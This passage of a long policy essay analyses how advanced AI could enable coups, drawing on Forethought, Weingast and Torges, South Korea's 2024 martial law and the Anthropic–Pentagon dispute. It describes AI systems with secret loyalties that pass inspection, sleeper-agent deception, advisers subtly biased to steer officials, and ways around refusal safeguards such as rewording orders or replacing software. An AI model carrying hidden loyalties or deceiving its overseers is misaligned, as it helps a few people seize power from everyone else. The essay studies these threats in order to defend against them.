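Long preparation also makes a secret harder to keep. If the risk of exposure is 1 per cent per person per month, ten people who plan for a year have only a 30 per cent chance of keeping their secret.

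Only people who know the purpose of the plan count towards n. Soldiers who carry out a coup often don't learn what they are part of until it is under way, if they learn at all, which is one reason coups involving thousands of troops have sometimes come as a surprise.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that members' risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that the leaders have recruited only people who would never talk, and a 10 per cent chance that they have recruited from a group full of doubters, each of whom has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plot. The average risk per person is still 1 per cent, but the plot now has about a 90 per cent chance of staying secret whether it has 100 members or 1,000. This may be another reason to recruit from a single community, as Assad did.

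The simple calculation can also overstate a plot's chance of staying secret. Leaders approach the people they trust most first, so later recruits are probably riskier. If each of the first ten members has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot and each of the next ninety has a 3 per cent chance, a plot of 100 has about a 0.06 chance of staying secret, compared with 0.37 if every member's risk were 1 per cent.

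A leak can weaken a coup without stopping it. On the afternoon before the Turkish attempt, an officer warned the intelligence service, so the plotters moved the start from the early hours of the morning to the evening, when the streets were still full of people who could come out against them.

AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot. Forethought suggests, for example, that AI systems could develop weapons without human researchers who might blow the whistle. In the table, cutting a plot from 1,000 members to 10 raises its chance of staying secret from almost nothing to 0.90. With the correlated risks in the example above, the same cut would raise the chance only from 0.90 to 0.93. AI would therefore help plots whose members have little in common much more than plots that a close-knit group could already keep secret.

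Even a smaller group could be discovered. Large AI projects leave records, use a lot of electricity and depend on staff who may notice what the systems are doing, even if nobody has told them the purpose. If closer monitoring raised each member's risk of exposure to 5 per cent, a group of ten would have only a 60 per cent chance of keeping its secret. The AI systems might also report a plot if their developers had given them a way to do so. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar worries that AI will replace the officials who might have objected before anyone has built a good reporting system.

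### How citizens agree that a ruler has gone too far

People who want to stop a ruler do not usually need secrecy, and there are far more of them, but nobody commands them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast 1997) models this problem with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate the rights of either group or both, and he loses power only if both challenge him.

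Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a group loses 3 if its rights are violated and 1 if it takes part in a challenge. If the ruler violates the rights of both groups and both challenge him, each loses 1 instead of 3. A group that challenges him alone loses 4, because it still suffers the violation. Challenging him is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other group will join in is more than one third.

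The groups find it harder to cooperate when only one of them is the victim. The other group would lose 1 by joining the challenge and gain nothing immediately, and the ruler can offer it a share of the proceeds. This second group has a reason to help only if it expects to be the next victim, or expects the first group to help it in return one day.

Weingast concludes that citizens can restrain a ruler if they agree in advance on what counts as a violation and are ready to react even when the victim is someone else. A constitution can help by stating the limits publicly, so that when a ruler crosses one, people know that others have seen it too. His main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had backed the Crown while it suppressed their rivals, the Whigs, but when James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined against him. The settlement that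 followed listed things a king could not do, which made future violations easier for both parties to recognise.

### Why small legal steps are hard to resist

A ruler can take power from citizens a little at a time, as Svolik's established autocrats did with their allies, so that they never have a clear moment to act. Suppose he takes ten steps, each of which leaves a group worse off by 0.4, and that a group still loses 1 by challenging him. No single step is worth challenging, even if the other group is certain to join in. Together the ten steps leave the group worse off by 4, so it should have resisted at the beginning. But it could see only a loss of 0.4 then, and anyone who predicted the other nine steps had no proof.

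Each step can also be lawful in form and look ordinary on its own. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, adopted a new constitution and a new electoral law, and lowered the compulsory retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Many democracies set a retirement age for judges and revise their electoral laws. Critics could object to the combination, but each time they had to persuade people who saw only one change and might have voted for the government.

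In Weingast's terms, such measures leave people unsure whether anyone has crossed a line, and therefore unsure whether others will think so. Forethought expects advanced AI to help leaders use such strategies by finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

Voters may also put up with a violation that they recognise. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Candidates who took such a position lost on average about 12 per cent of their vote share. When the candidates differed on party and policy as much as they do in real elections, only about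 3.5 per cent of voters abandoned their preferred candidate for behaving undemocratically. More partisan voters were less willing to do so.

Graham and Svolik then studied a real contest, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. The evening before election day, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before and after the assault. Gianforte won, and the comparison again suggested that many partisans would not desert their candidate.

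These results come from one polarised country, and a swing of 3.5 per cent can decide a close election. They also concern positions much less drastic than cancelling an election or sending soldiers into parliament. But these are the kinds of position a careful leader would take, and few voters were willing to give up anything they wanted in order to punish a politician for taking them.

### South Korea, December 2024

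The president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, acted much more abruptly when he declared martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He said this was necessary to protect the country from "anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. Yoon had told his cabinet about the plan only minutes before the announcement, and most of the ministers he consulted were against it.

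The plan had stayed within a small circle that included the defence minister and a few commanders. An opposition lawmaker, Kim Min-seok, had warned for months that the government was preparing martial law, but officials had dismissed this as a conspiracy theory. The announcement was so unexpected that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, at first thought the video was a deepfake, as he later told journalists.

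At 11 p.m. a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control. Police were already restricting access to the Assembly building. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so at least 151 of the 300 members had to get into the building and vote.

On his way to the Assembly, Lee broadcast live from his phone and asked citizens to come there. He climbed a fence to get in, as did the speaker, Woo Won-shik, who was 67. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some blocked military vehicles and argued with soldiers. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, declared within about half an hour that martial law was wrong and that he would stop it. His statement showed the president's supporters and the armed forces that this was more than a quarrel between government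 and opposition.

The secrecy that had protected the plan also delayed the special forces. Their helicopters had to cross restricted airspace over Seoul, and the officers who controlled it withheld permission for around 40 minutes because nobody had told them what the flights were for. The helicopters landed shortly before midnight, and soldiers broke windows to enter the building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers.

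The soldiers had not reached the chamber when the lawmakers voted at about 1 a.m., roughly two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law. All 190 members present voted to end it, including 18 from Yoon's party. The other 90 members of his party did not take part. The troops then began to withdraw, and at about 4.30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law, Yoon announced that he would lift it.

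Soldiers' reluctance helped. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, which Yoon denied. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said that the lawmakers had been able to vote because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

The resisters had several advantages that Weingast's model would predict. The president had declared martial law on national television, so everyone could see that he had crossed a line. Many South Koreans remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju, and knew where it could lead. The constitution also specified what lawmakers had to do and how many of them had to do it. The Assembly building was an obvious place to meet, which helps a great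 deal in a coordination game.

Yoon also made mistakes that another leader might avoid. He left phones and the internet working, and his forces failed to close the building before the lawmakers arrived. The case shows that resistance is not always too slow, but the margin was narrow. If a few dozen more lawmakers had been unable to get in, they would not have had a majority, and a force that did not hesitate might have reached the chamber in time.

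The lawmakers' agreement also weakened once the emergency was over. They had agreed that soldiers should leave parliament, but they did not immediately agree on what should happen to President Yoon, who had sent them. On 7 December most of his party boycotted a vote to impeach him, and the motion failed. A second vote suspended him a week later.

### Surveillance and the cost of going first

AI can make resistance riskier by making it easier to identify the people who start it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied this in China using records of local protests and government purchases of facial-recognition systems since the early 2010s. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. Protests are more common in good weather, so the researchers tested whether the technology reduced them by comparing how much they increased in good weather in different places.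 The increase was smaller in places that had bought more of the technology.

This evidence is about an older kind of AI, used by police in an established autocracy. It does not show whether surveillance would stop millions of people from reacting to a sudden coup. But the effect fits Weingast's model. In the example where both groups are victims, suppose surveillance raises the payoff a group gives up by challenging the ruler from 1 to 2. A group should then act only if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above two thirds, up from one third. If it must give up 3, a challenge is never worthwhile. A ruler may therefore be able to prevent a mass protest without mass arrests if he can make enough people doubt that others will join.

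The same tools make plots harder to keep secret, so they help whoever operates them. A dictator who can monitor his officers is safer from the insiders who have removed most of his predecessors. An elected government could use monitoring against military plotters, and a president planning an executive coup could use it against judges and opposition leaders. Surveillance therefore makes takeover easier for those who already control the state and harder for everyone else, unless courts or legislatures also control how the tools are used.

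### Persuasion and false signals

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating money is very different from obeying an illegal order or staying at home during a coup, and people who can see that a leader is seizing power have reason to distrust the leader's messages. Still, the result suggests that a campaign with enough computing power could hold very large numbers of personal conversations without hiring a canvasser for each one.

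In the coup game, a plotter can get more from changing expectations than from changing loyalties. Suppose the officer with d = 12 thinks the coup has a 40 per cent chance of success. To recruit him by changing only his politics, the plotter would have to push d below −6, which means making him dislike a government he now likes. But the officer would also join, with his politics unchanged, if the plotter convinced him that the chance was 75 per cent.

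False reports had this effect before AI. Orbach writes that in Moscow in 1991, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation about troops deserting the plotters in large numbers, until the plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on parliament. AI makes such signals easier to invent, for example with a fake video of a general surrendering, or with thousands of accounts posing as residents of a city where resistance has supposedly ended.

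Fakes may also weaken the signals that plotters need. An officer who knows that anyone can forge a general's voice has less reason to believe a message that the army has changed sides. He may rely instead on people he can meet, on authenticated military channels, or on what he believed before the message arrived, which in a stable democracy will be that a coup is unlikely to succeed. Defenders face the same doubt. Lee's first reaction to Yoon's announcement shows how easily people can now mistake a real emergency for a fake one, and a delay of an hour or two that night could have changed the result.

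Orbach expects that neither side in a modern coup will be able to silence the other, so both will have to compete to be believed. AI helps whichever side already has trusted channels, so it does not clearly favour plotters in that competition. Plotters who hold high office will have more of these channels than other plotters.

### When everyone asks the same advisers

A slower danger comes from the AI systems that people use to understand politics. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a fictional American company, Apex AI, which supplies the government's AI advisers in the early 2030s. When the president proposes to block one of the company's mergers, models produced for the government predict economic collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers get the answer that the merger is in the national interest. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' systems. The advisers'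 bias is too subtle for less advanced systems to detect.

The scenario shows how such interference could work but isn't evidence that it will. Its weakest assumption is that people would keep trusting advisers with an obvious commercial interest. Hadshar told Qureshi that severe bias might do less harm than moderate bias, because people might stop using the systems. But she also expects events and information to move too fast for anyone to keep up without AI filters. She is particularly concerned about the sources that journalists and the Supreme Court will rely on, because small groups like these can be more important checks on power than the general public.

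Biased advisers could damage coordination even without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler. Suppose that 60 per cent of officials would refuse an illegal order if they thought that at least half of their colleagues would refuse too. If each official privately asks an adviser and hears that only a fifth would refuse, they will all comply. Each will then see the others complying and conclude that the adviser was right. This kind of lie is harder to contradict in public than one broadcast on television, because thousands of private answers are difficult to compare, particularly if each is worded differently.

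If legislators, courts and newspapers use AI systems from competing companies, a bias in one system is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others. Hadshar recommends giving the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists access to the most advanced AI, as well as the executive, and giving the public tools for fact-checking and forecasting. She also wants companies and governments to disclose more about what their systems can do and what deals they have made. All this has to be in place before a crisis. The lawmakers in Seoul used phones and procedures they already had, and would have had no time to arrange anything new.

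Such tools could help most with backsliding. An AI system that tracked every new law, appointment and procurement contract could show citizens after the third minor change, instead of the tenth, that the changes are adding up to a large one. It could also help groups find out how many others object, which people in Weingast's model don't know. A ruler's supporters would dismiss some of these warnings as partisan, sometimes correctly, as they do with warnings from people.

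Whether better warnings would lead to action is much less certain. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, the candidate descriptions stated undemocratic positions outright, so voters did not need a tool to detect them. Most voters still chose the candidate whose party and policies they preferred.

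## Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient machines

The main objection to the claim that a takeover needs many people's cooperation is that a machine built to obey its commander would carry out any order immediately. An officer who receives an illegal order can wait to see what his colleagues do, and a coup can fail while he waits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this objection in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups.

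They mean AI far more capable than any in use today. It would outperform the best human experts at work such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and it would control robots that could do the jobs of soldiers and labourers. In April 2025 they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI was plausible within five or ten years, but acknowledged broad disagreement about this.

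### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law or the institution. Soldiers and officials obey a leader only up to a point. If AI systems can do their jobs, and the leader can install systems with singular loyalty to him, he no longer has to worry about soldiers and officials refusing his orders.

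The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in the posts where a refusal would matter, and on an army or government having adopted it there on a large scale. It also depends on the systems obeying the leader over the law. Forethought doesn't expect that by default, because there will be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But its report gives an example of this happening without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out illegal orders in some situations.

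An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly obeys someone other than its apparent user or owner. According to Forethought, the most likely beneficiary is the head of an AI company, who could have one generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next. An army or ministry might later test these systems, find nothing wrong, and install them.

This argument makes the same assumptions as the argument about singular loyalty, except that the buyer no longer has to agree to the arrangement and the deception has to survive inspection. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought describes the deception in today's systems as basic and easy to discover. Putting it into a prominent model would also take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Detection may improve as quickly as concealment, but Forethought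 worries that inspectors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

Exclusive access means a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. They could use these capabilities to plan a political campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution or hack an army's automated weapons. They might also secretly build their own armed force, and a later section examines what that would cost. Only hacking the weapons requires an army to have replaced soldiers with machines, so this argument depends less on deployment than the arguments about loyalty do.

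A takeover by a company's chief executive depends more on a large and lasting lead. Forethought notes that by April 2025 only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever held the top score on a difficult test of scientific knowledge, and that rising costs could reduce the number of competitors. Companies also use their models internally for months before releasing them, but many employees have access during that time. A chief executive would have exclusive access only if the company shut out or replaced most of those employees.

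The three risks can also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys only him has fewer human colleagues who might catch him adding a secret loyalty. If he also has the best AI, outsiders will find it harder to detect what he has done.

### How one refusal can stop an order

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains what an army would lose by automating. He describes an army as a network in which orders enter at the top and each level breaks them into smaller orders for the level below. A plan to capture an island eventually becomes an instruction to steer one ship to one place. The general controls the force only because the people below him break down his orders faithfully.

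They also have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. Torges calls this a safety valve. If a general turns against the government, the people who receive his orders can stop them from passing through the whole army.

Automation removes people from this network one level at a time. Under the US Air Force's plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. One level up, a lead drone can take a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide it among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why this could not continue until one person commands a fully automated force. The danger grows long before that, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive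 share of the army.

Suppose that an army has 100 units and that a plotter needs at least 30 of them. Each unit's commander independently has a 10 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order. On average ten will obey, and the chance that 30 or more do is about 1 in 40 million. Now suppose that 40 of the units are automated and answer to one controller, who also has a 10 per cent chance of obeying. The plotter's chance of success rises to 10 per cent, because the controller can supply enough units whatever the other commanders do.

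How an army divides command can matter as much as how many people share it. In the next table, all 100 units are automated and divided as equally as possible among the controllers. Each controller still has a 10 per cent chance of obeying the plotter, who still needs 30 units.

| Controllers | Units each | Controllers the plotter needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 30 | about 1 in 40 million |
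| 20 | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 33 or 34 | 1 | 27.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10.0% |

Dividing an automated army among three controllers is more dangerous than giving it to one if each share is large enough for a coup, because a plotter then has three people to try to recruit. Division helps only if no single share is large enough to seize power. Even then, ten controllers provide far less protection than a hundred commanders did.

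These figures assume that people decide independently, which officers in a coup do not. Suppose the plotter has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the army that he will win. If he convinces them, 91 per cent of commanders obey, and if he doesn't, only 1 per cent do. Each commander still has a 10 per cent chance of obeying overall, but the plotter's chance of getting 30 of 100 human units is now about 10 per cent, the same as with a single controller.

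So a human army is a weaker safeguard than "1 in 40 million" suggests, and a country that automates its army loses less protection than the simple comparison implies. It still loses some, because human commanders can change their minds during a coup, as some did in Moscow. Opponents of a coup can also appeal to hundreds of officers and their soldiers, whereas with an automated force they would have to appeal to the few people who control it, one of whom may be the plotter.

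### How slowly armed forces change

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) gives reasons to think automated armies are a long way off. He once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones and vehicles. By his account, AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the whole internet and the power grid. People operate such equipment, guard it and generally keep it off the internet.

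The same is true of most of what the US armed forces own. They have more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. Most drones now sold as "AI-enabled" have human pilots and use narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task. Someone has to switch on a small drone before it can fly, and crews launch larger attack drones from catapults.

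Steckler also argues that armed forces are slow to replace equipment even when something better is available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force first fielded the A-10 attack aircraft in 1975, recommended replacing it in 1986, and was still flying it decades later. Steckler cites an August 2026 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, on the barriers to AI's spread through the US military.

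He is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, so his evidence applies only in part to a president or general. A president doesn't have to hack a helicopter, because he can order its crew to take off. But the crew can refuse, and if equipment takes decades to replace, crews will keep that ability for a long time, which supports the sceptic.

Steckler also doubts that people would be careless enough to hand over control of the military to AI. This argument applies less well to a leader who wants machines that obey only him, because he would be handing over control on purpose. He would not need to automate two million troops and could begin with the forces around the capital. Old and new equipment can also coexist for years, as horses and tanks did in the US Army, so the average speed of change is a poor guide to how quickly one well-funded unit could change.

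War can also make armies adopt new technology faster. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, about two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. But its drones have needed large numbers of pilots and technicians. An army can therefore adopt drones very quickly and still depend on people almost as much as before. Only machines that work without crews would make a plotter much less dependent on people.

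A Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. This guards against a weapon that acts without anyone's approval. It does much less against an illegal order, because a commander who sent a thousand machines against the legislature could still be exercising human judgement.

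### Whether part of the army is enough

A plotter may not need a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups, but the outcome then depends on what the other forces do. If 40 automated units obey him, he faces six opposing units when a tenth of the 60 human units resist, and 42 when seven tenths do. Steckler's evidence is relevant because human units with crewed, offline equipment could still fight after a cyberattack on the automated ones.

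We cannot tell from past coups how many soldiers would fight a robot force. If officers mainly want to be on the winning side, as Singh found, robots that moved within minutes and never hesitated might keep human units in their barracks by looking certain to win. But an officer who won't fire on fellow soldiers doesn't have that reason to spare a robot. He might also find it easier to serve under a rival general than under someone who plans to replace him with a machine.

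The plotter would also have to hold the rest of the country. In Syria, Assad had too few loyal units to do this. Automated units might cover more territory because they need no rest, but they would still need fuel, spare parts and repairs. A partly automated army is therefore enough for a coup if everyone else stays passive, but it may not be if many people resist.

### Whether machines could refuse

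Machines that replace soldiers and officials could still refuse illegal orders, if developers can build them to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when the people they work for tell them not to. Forethought makes a similar recommendation and suggests putting such rules into model specs, the documents that describe how a company wants its AI to behave and that the company trains it to follow.

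The cases that matter most in a coup are the ones where the law is hardest to apply. If a president declares an emergency, he and his opponents will disagree about whether it is lawful, and the courts may take months to decide. Forethought considers several ways an AI system could handle unclear rules and finds a danger in each.

- The system could follow what the author of a rule intended. That would give the author great power, because he might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
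- It could predict how a court or special committee would rule. If every system deferred to that committee completely, the committee could stage a coup itself.
- It could interpret the text for itself. A clever lawyer, or a clever AI system, might then find a loophole.

Forethought does not choose among these. It recommends testing systems on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before anyone deploys them.

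A narrower rule may be easier to test. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with a domestic insurrection by people. This would be the kind of clear line that helps citizens in Weingast's model, but machines could still close a parliament without firing a shot.

If a rule like this worked, machines could refuse orders more reliably than soldiers. General Xu's superiors in Beijing could replace him with someone who obeyed, but if every robot ran the same software and that software refused, there would be no obedient robot to send instead.

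The drawback is that the robots would also fail together. Suppose a system refuses an illegal order 99 per cent of the time, and a commander can reword the order until it obeys. If each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give him a 63 per cent chance of success. Forethought warns that commanders could use AI to write persuasive legal justifications, which would make each attempt more likely to succeed. A system that recorded every attempt and alerted a court after the second would be much safer, but only if the commander could not switch off the alert.

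If his government controls its own AI, he might also replace the software with a version that lacks the rule, whereas he could not remove a soldier's conscience with an update. Forethought's proposed defences include requiring several people to approve changes to a model, and keeping a digital fingerprint of the original in several safe places so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has altered the model. These measures would expose or delay a change but would not make anyone reverse it.

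Split command relies on people instead. An army can require several officials to approve any order to a large automated force, and perhaps let a court veto it. If two officials decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that both approve it is 1 per cent. With three officials it is 0.1 per cent. But if the plotter appoints both officials and each is 80 per cent likely to agree, the chance is 64 per cent. Requiring a second approval protects the country only if the plotter did not choose the second official and cannot quickly dismiss them.

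Buying machines from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them has built in a secret loyalty, because its systems make up only part of the army. Forethought adds that the suppliers should not all depend on AI from the same company, which could otherwise corrupt all their products at once. Using several suppliers would do little against singular loyalty, because a president could require all of them to build systems that put him first.

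### Which safeguards commanders want

Torges compares automated armies with nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force under the control of a few people. He divides nuclear states' safeguards into three kinds. "Integrity of command" ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example through coded authentication. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, so that a single failure does not spread everywhere. "Soundness of command" checks the orders of the person at the top by requiring someone else's agreement or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

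Torges thinks that commanders have good reasons to support integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and faulty machines. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and it usually requires their consent. So a government is most likely to build an automated army that is hard for outsiders to steal but easy for its own commander to misuse. Such an army would make a coup by hackers or junior officers harder but do little to prevent an executive coup.

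Legislatures have a say as well as commanders, because they can attach conditions to the money they provide. Forethought hopes that even powerful leaders will support limits while none of them knows who would be able to seize power. It also puts some hope in contracts between governments and AI companies, since a government cannot change a contract on its own. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about the terms of such a contract.

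### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already in use on classified US military systems when the company and the Pentagon began to dispute how it could be used. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to remove its limits, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

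Hegseth responded on 3 March by declaring Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, which allowed the department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic also lost a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck one down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

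The appeals court's reasons bear on whether machines can refuse. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the government to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also held that the law did not require Anthropic to have hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought that it did.

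Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic had by then resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority still held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also decided that the exclusion was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to the company's public statements on AI safety.

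Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, when the court had not yet announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

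Meanwhile, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its research, was a little less categorical on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports him as saying that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the things the company refused to do. The same report, citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models during the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed.

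The refusal kept the Pentagon from getting Claude without the limits, but the Pentagon can buy AI from other companies. One company's refusal can delay a government and may draw public attention to what the government wants. To stop the government altogether, every supplier with good enough AI would have to refuse.

Anthropic estimated that being excluded for its refusal had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Adevărul reports. It still joined the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing. A supplier that depended on military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

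The Pentagon was asking for lawful uses, so the dispute did not test whether a company or a machine would refuse to take part in a coup. In principle, a model that refused only illegal orders would have met the Pentagon's demand. In practice, such a model might still be excluded. The court accepted that a model's possible refusal during an operation could justify excluding it, and a model that judges for itself what is lawful will sometimes refuse when its commander thinks it should not. Armies already accept this risk with soldiers, who may refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a legislature could decide to accept it with machines.

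A private company may also not be the right body to refuse. A company that could stop an elected government's army from acting would have a lot of power itself, and Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The reasons for wanting a check on the president also apply to anyone who could switch off his forces. A rule made by a legislature and enforced by a court would avoid part of this problem, if neither the president nor the company could change it alone.

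### Seoul with an automated force

Suppose President Yoon had sent machines to the National Assembly instead of troops and police when he declared martial law in December 2024. Yoon, the lawmakers and the crowd otherwise behave as they did that night.

If the machines had put his orders above the law, he probably would have prevented the vote. Without the 40-minute wait for permission to fly over Seoul, the force could have landed at around 11.15 p.m., well over an hour and a half before the lawmakers voted. Machines would not have argued with the crowd or carried out their orders half-heartedly. To stop the vote, they would only have had to keep enough lawmakers out that fewer than 151 were in the chamber. If people still controlled the airspace, the machines might have arrived as late as the soldiers did, but they would not have hesitated once there.

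The result is less certain if the machines' developers had trained them to follow the law. The South Korean constitution lets a president declare martial law, so the machines could not have refused every order given under it. They would have had to work out within minutes that he could not use martial law to stop the Assembly from meeting, in a case the Constitutional Court had months to consider. A specific rule against obstructing the Assembly would have worked better than a general instruction to obey the law, as long as someone had thought of it beforehand and Yoon could not delete it.

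Whether requiring a second approval would have stopped the plan depends on who had to give it. The defence minister was part of the plan and would have consented, but the speaker of the Assembly would have refused. A commander like those Torges describes would have preferred the minister as the second approver.

If the special forces alone had been automated, Yoon could have taken the Assembly building with them and left every human unit in its barracks. The lawmakers might then have met and voted somewhere else, perhaps while broadcasting on their phones. Yoon would have called the vote invalid. Human soldiers and police across the country would have had to choose between a president whose machines held the building and a majority of the Assembly's members. Whatever they chose, Yoon would still have needed civil servants, train drivers and power-station engineers to come to work on the morning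 of 4 December.

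## Strikes, taxes and the bargaining power of workers

A president like Yoon would still have needed workers, and those workers could have refused together to work or pay taxes. This is the economic form of the argument that rulers depend on obedience. Such a refusal can limit a ruler even if every soldier obeys, because soldiers can arrest strikers but can't easily do their jobs.

### The Kapp Putsch

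In March 1920 the German government was disbanding the Freikorps, right-wing paramilitary units, to comply with the Treaty of Versailles. General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, sent one of these units into Berlin on 13 March, and Kapp declared himself chancellor. The defence minister wanted to fight, but all but one of the generals he consulted advised against it. Most of the ministers fled to Dresden and then Stuttgart.

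Before leaving, the government's press chief handed Arnold Brecht, a senior official in the Chancellery, a call for a general strike, which Brecht passed to the newspapers. In his memoir, published online as *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) recalls telephoning his brother to ask what he should do in the half hour before the troops arrived. His brother didn't know, but was going to fill his own bathtub because he expected the strike to cut off the water.

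By Monday the strike had left Berlin without electricity, gas or running water. It also stopped factories, transport and shops across the country, according to *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin (1920)* from German History in Documents and Images. The central bank refused to pay the plotters. On 17 March, four days after taking the capital, Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up.

Brecht thinks the shallowness of the plot and the loyalty of most senior officials mattered as much as the strike. He himself walked out with the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat so that Kapp's decrees would lack an official mark. Since the strike and the officials' refusal happened together, we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone. The strike was also hard to stop, because the unions kept it going until 22 March to press their own demands. This weakened the government they had just helped save.

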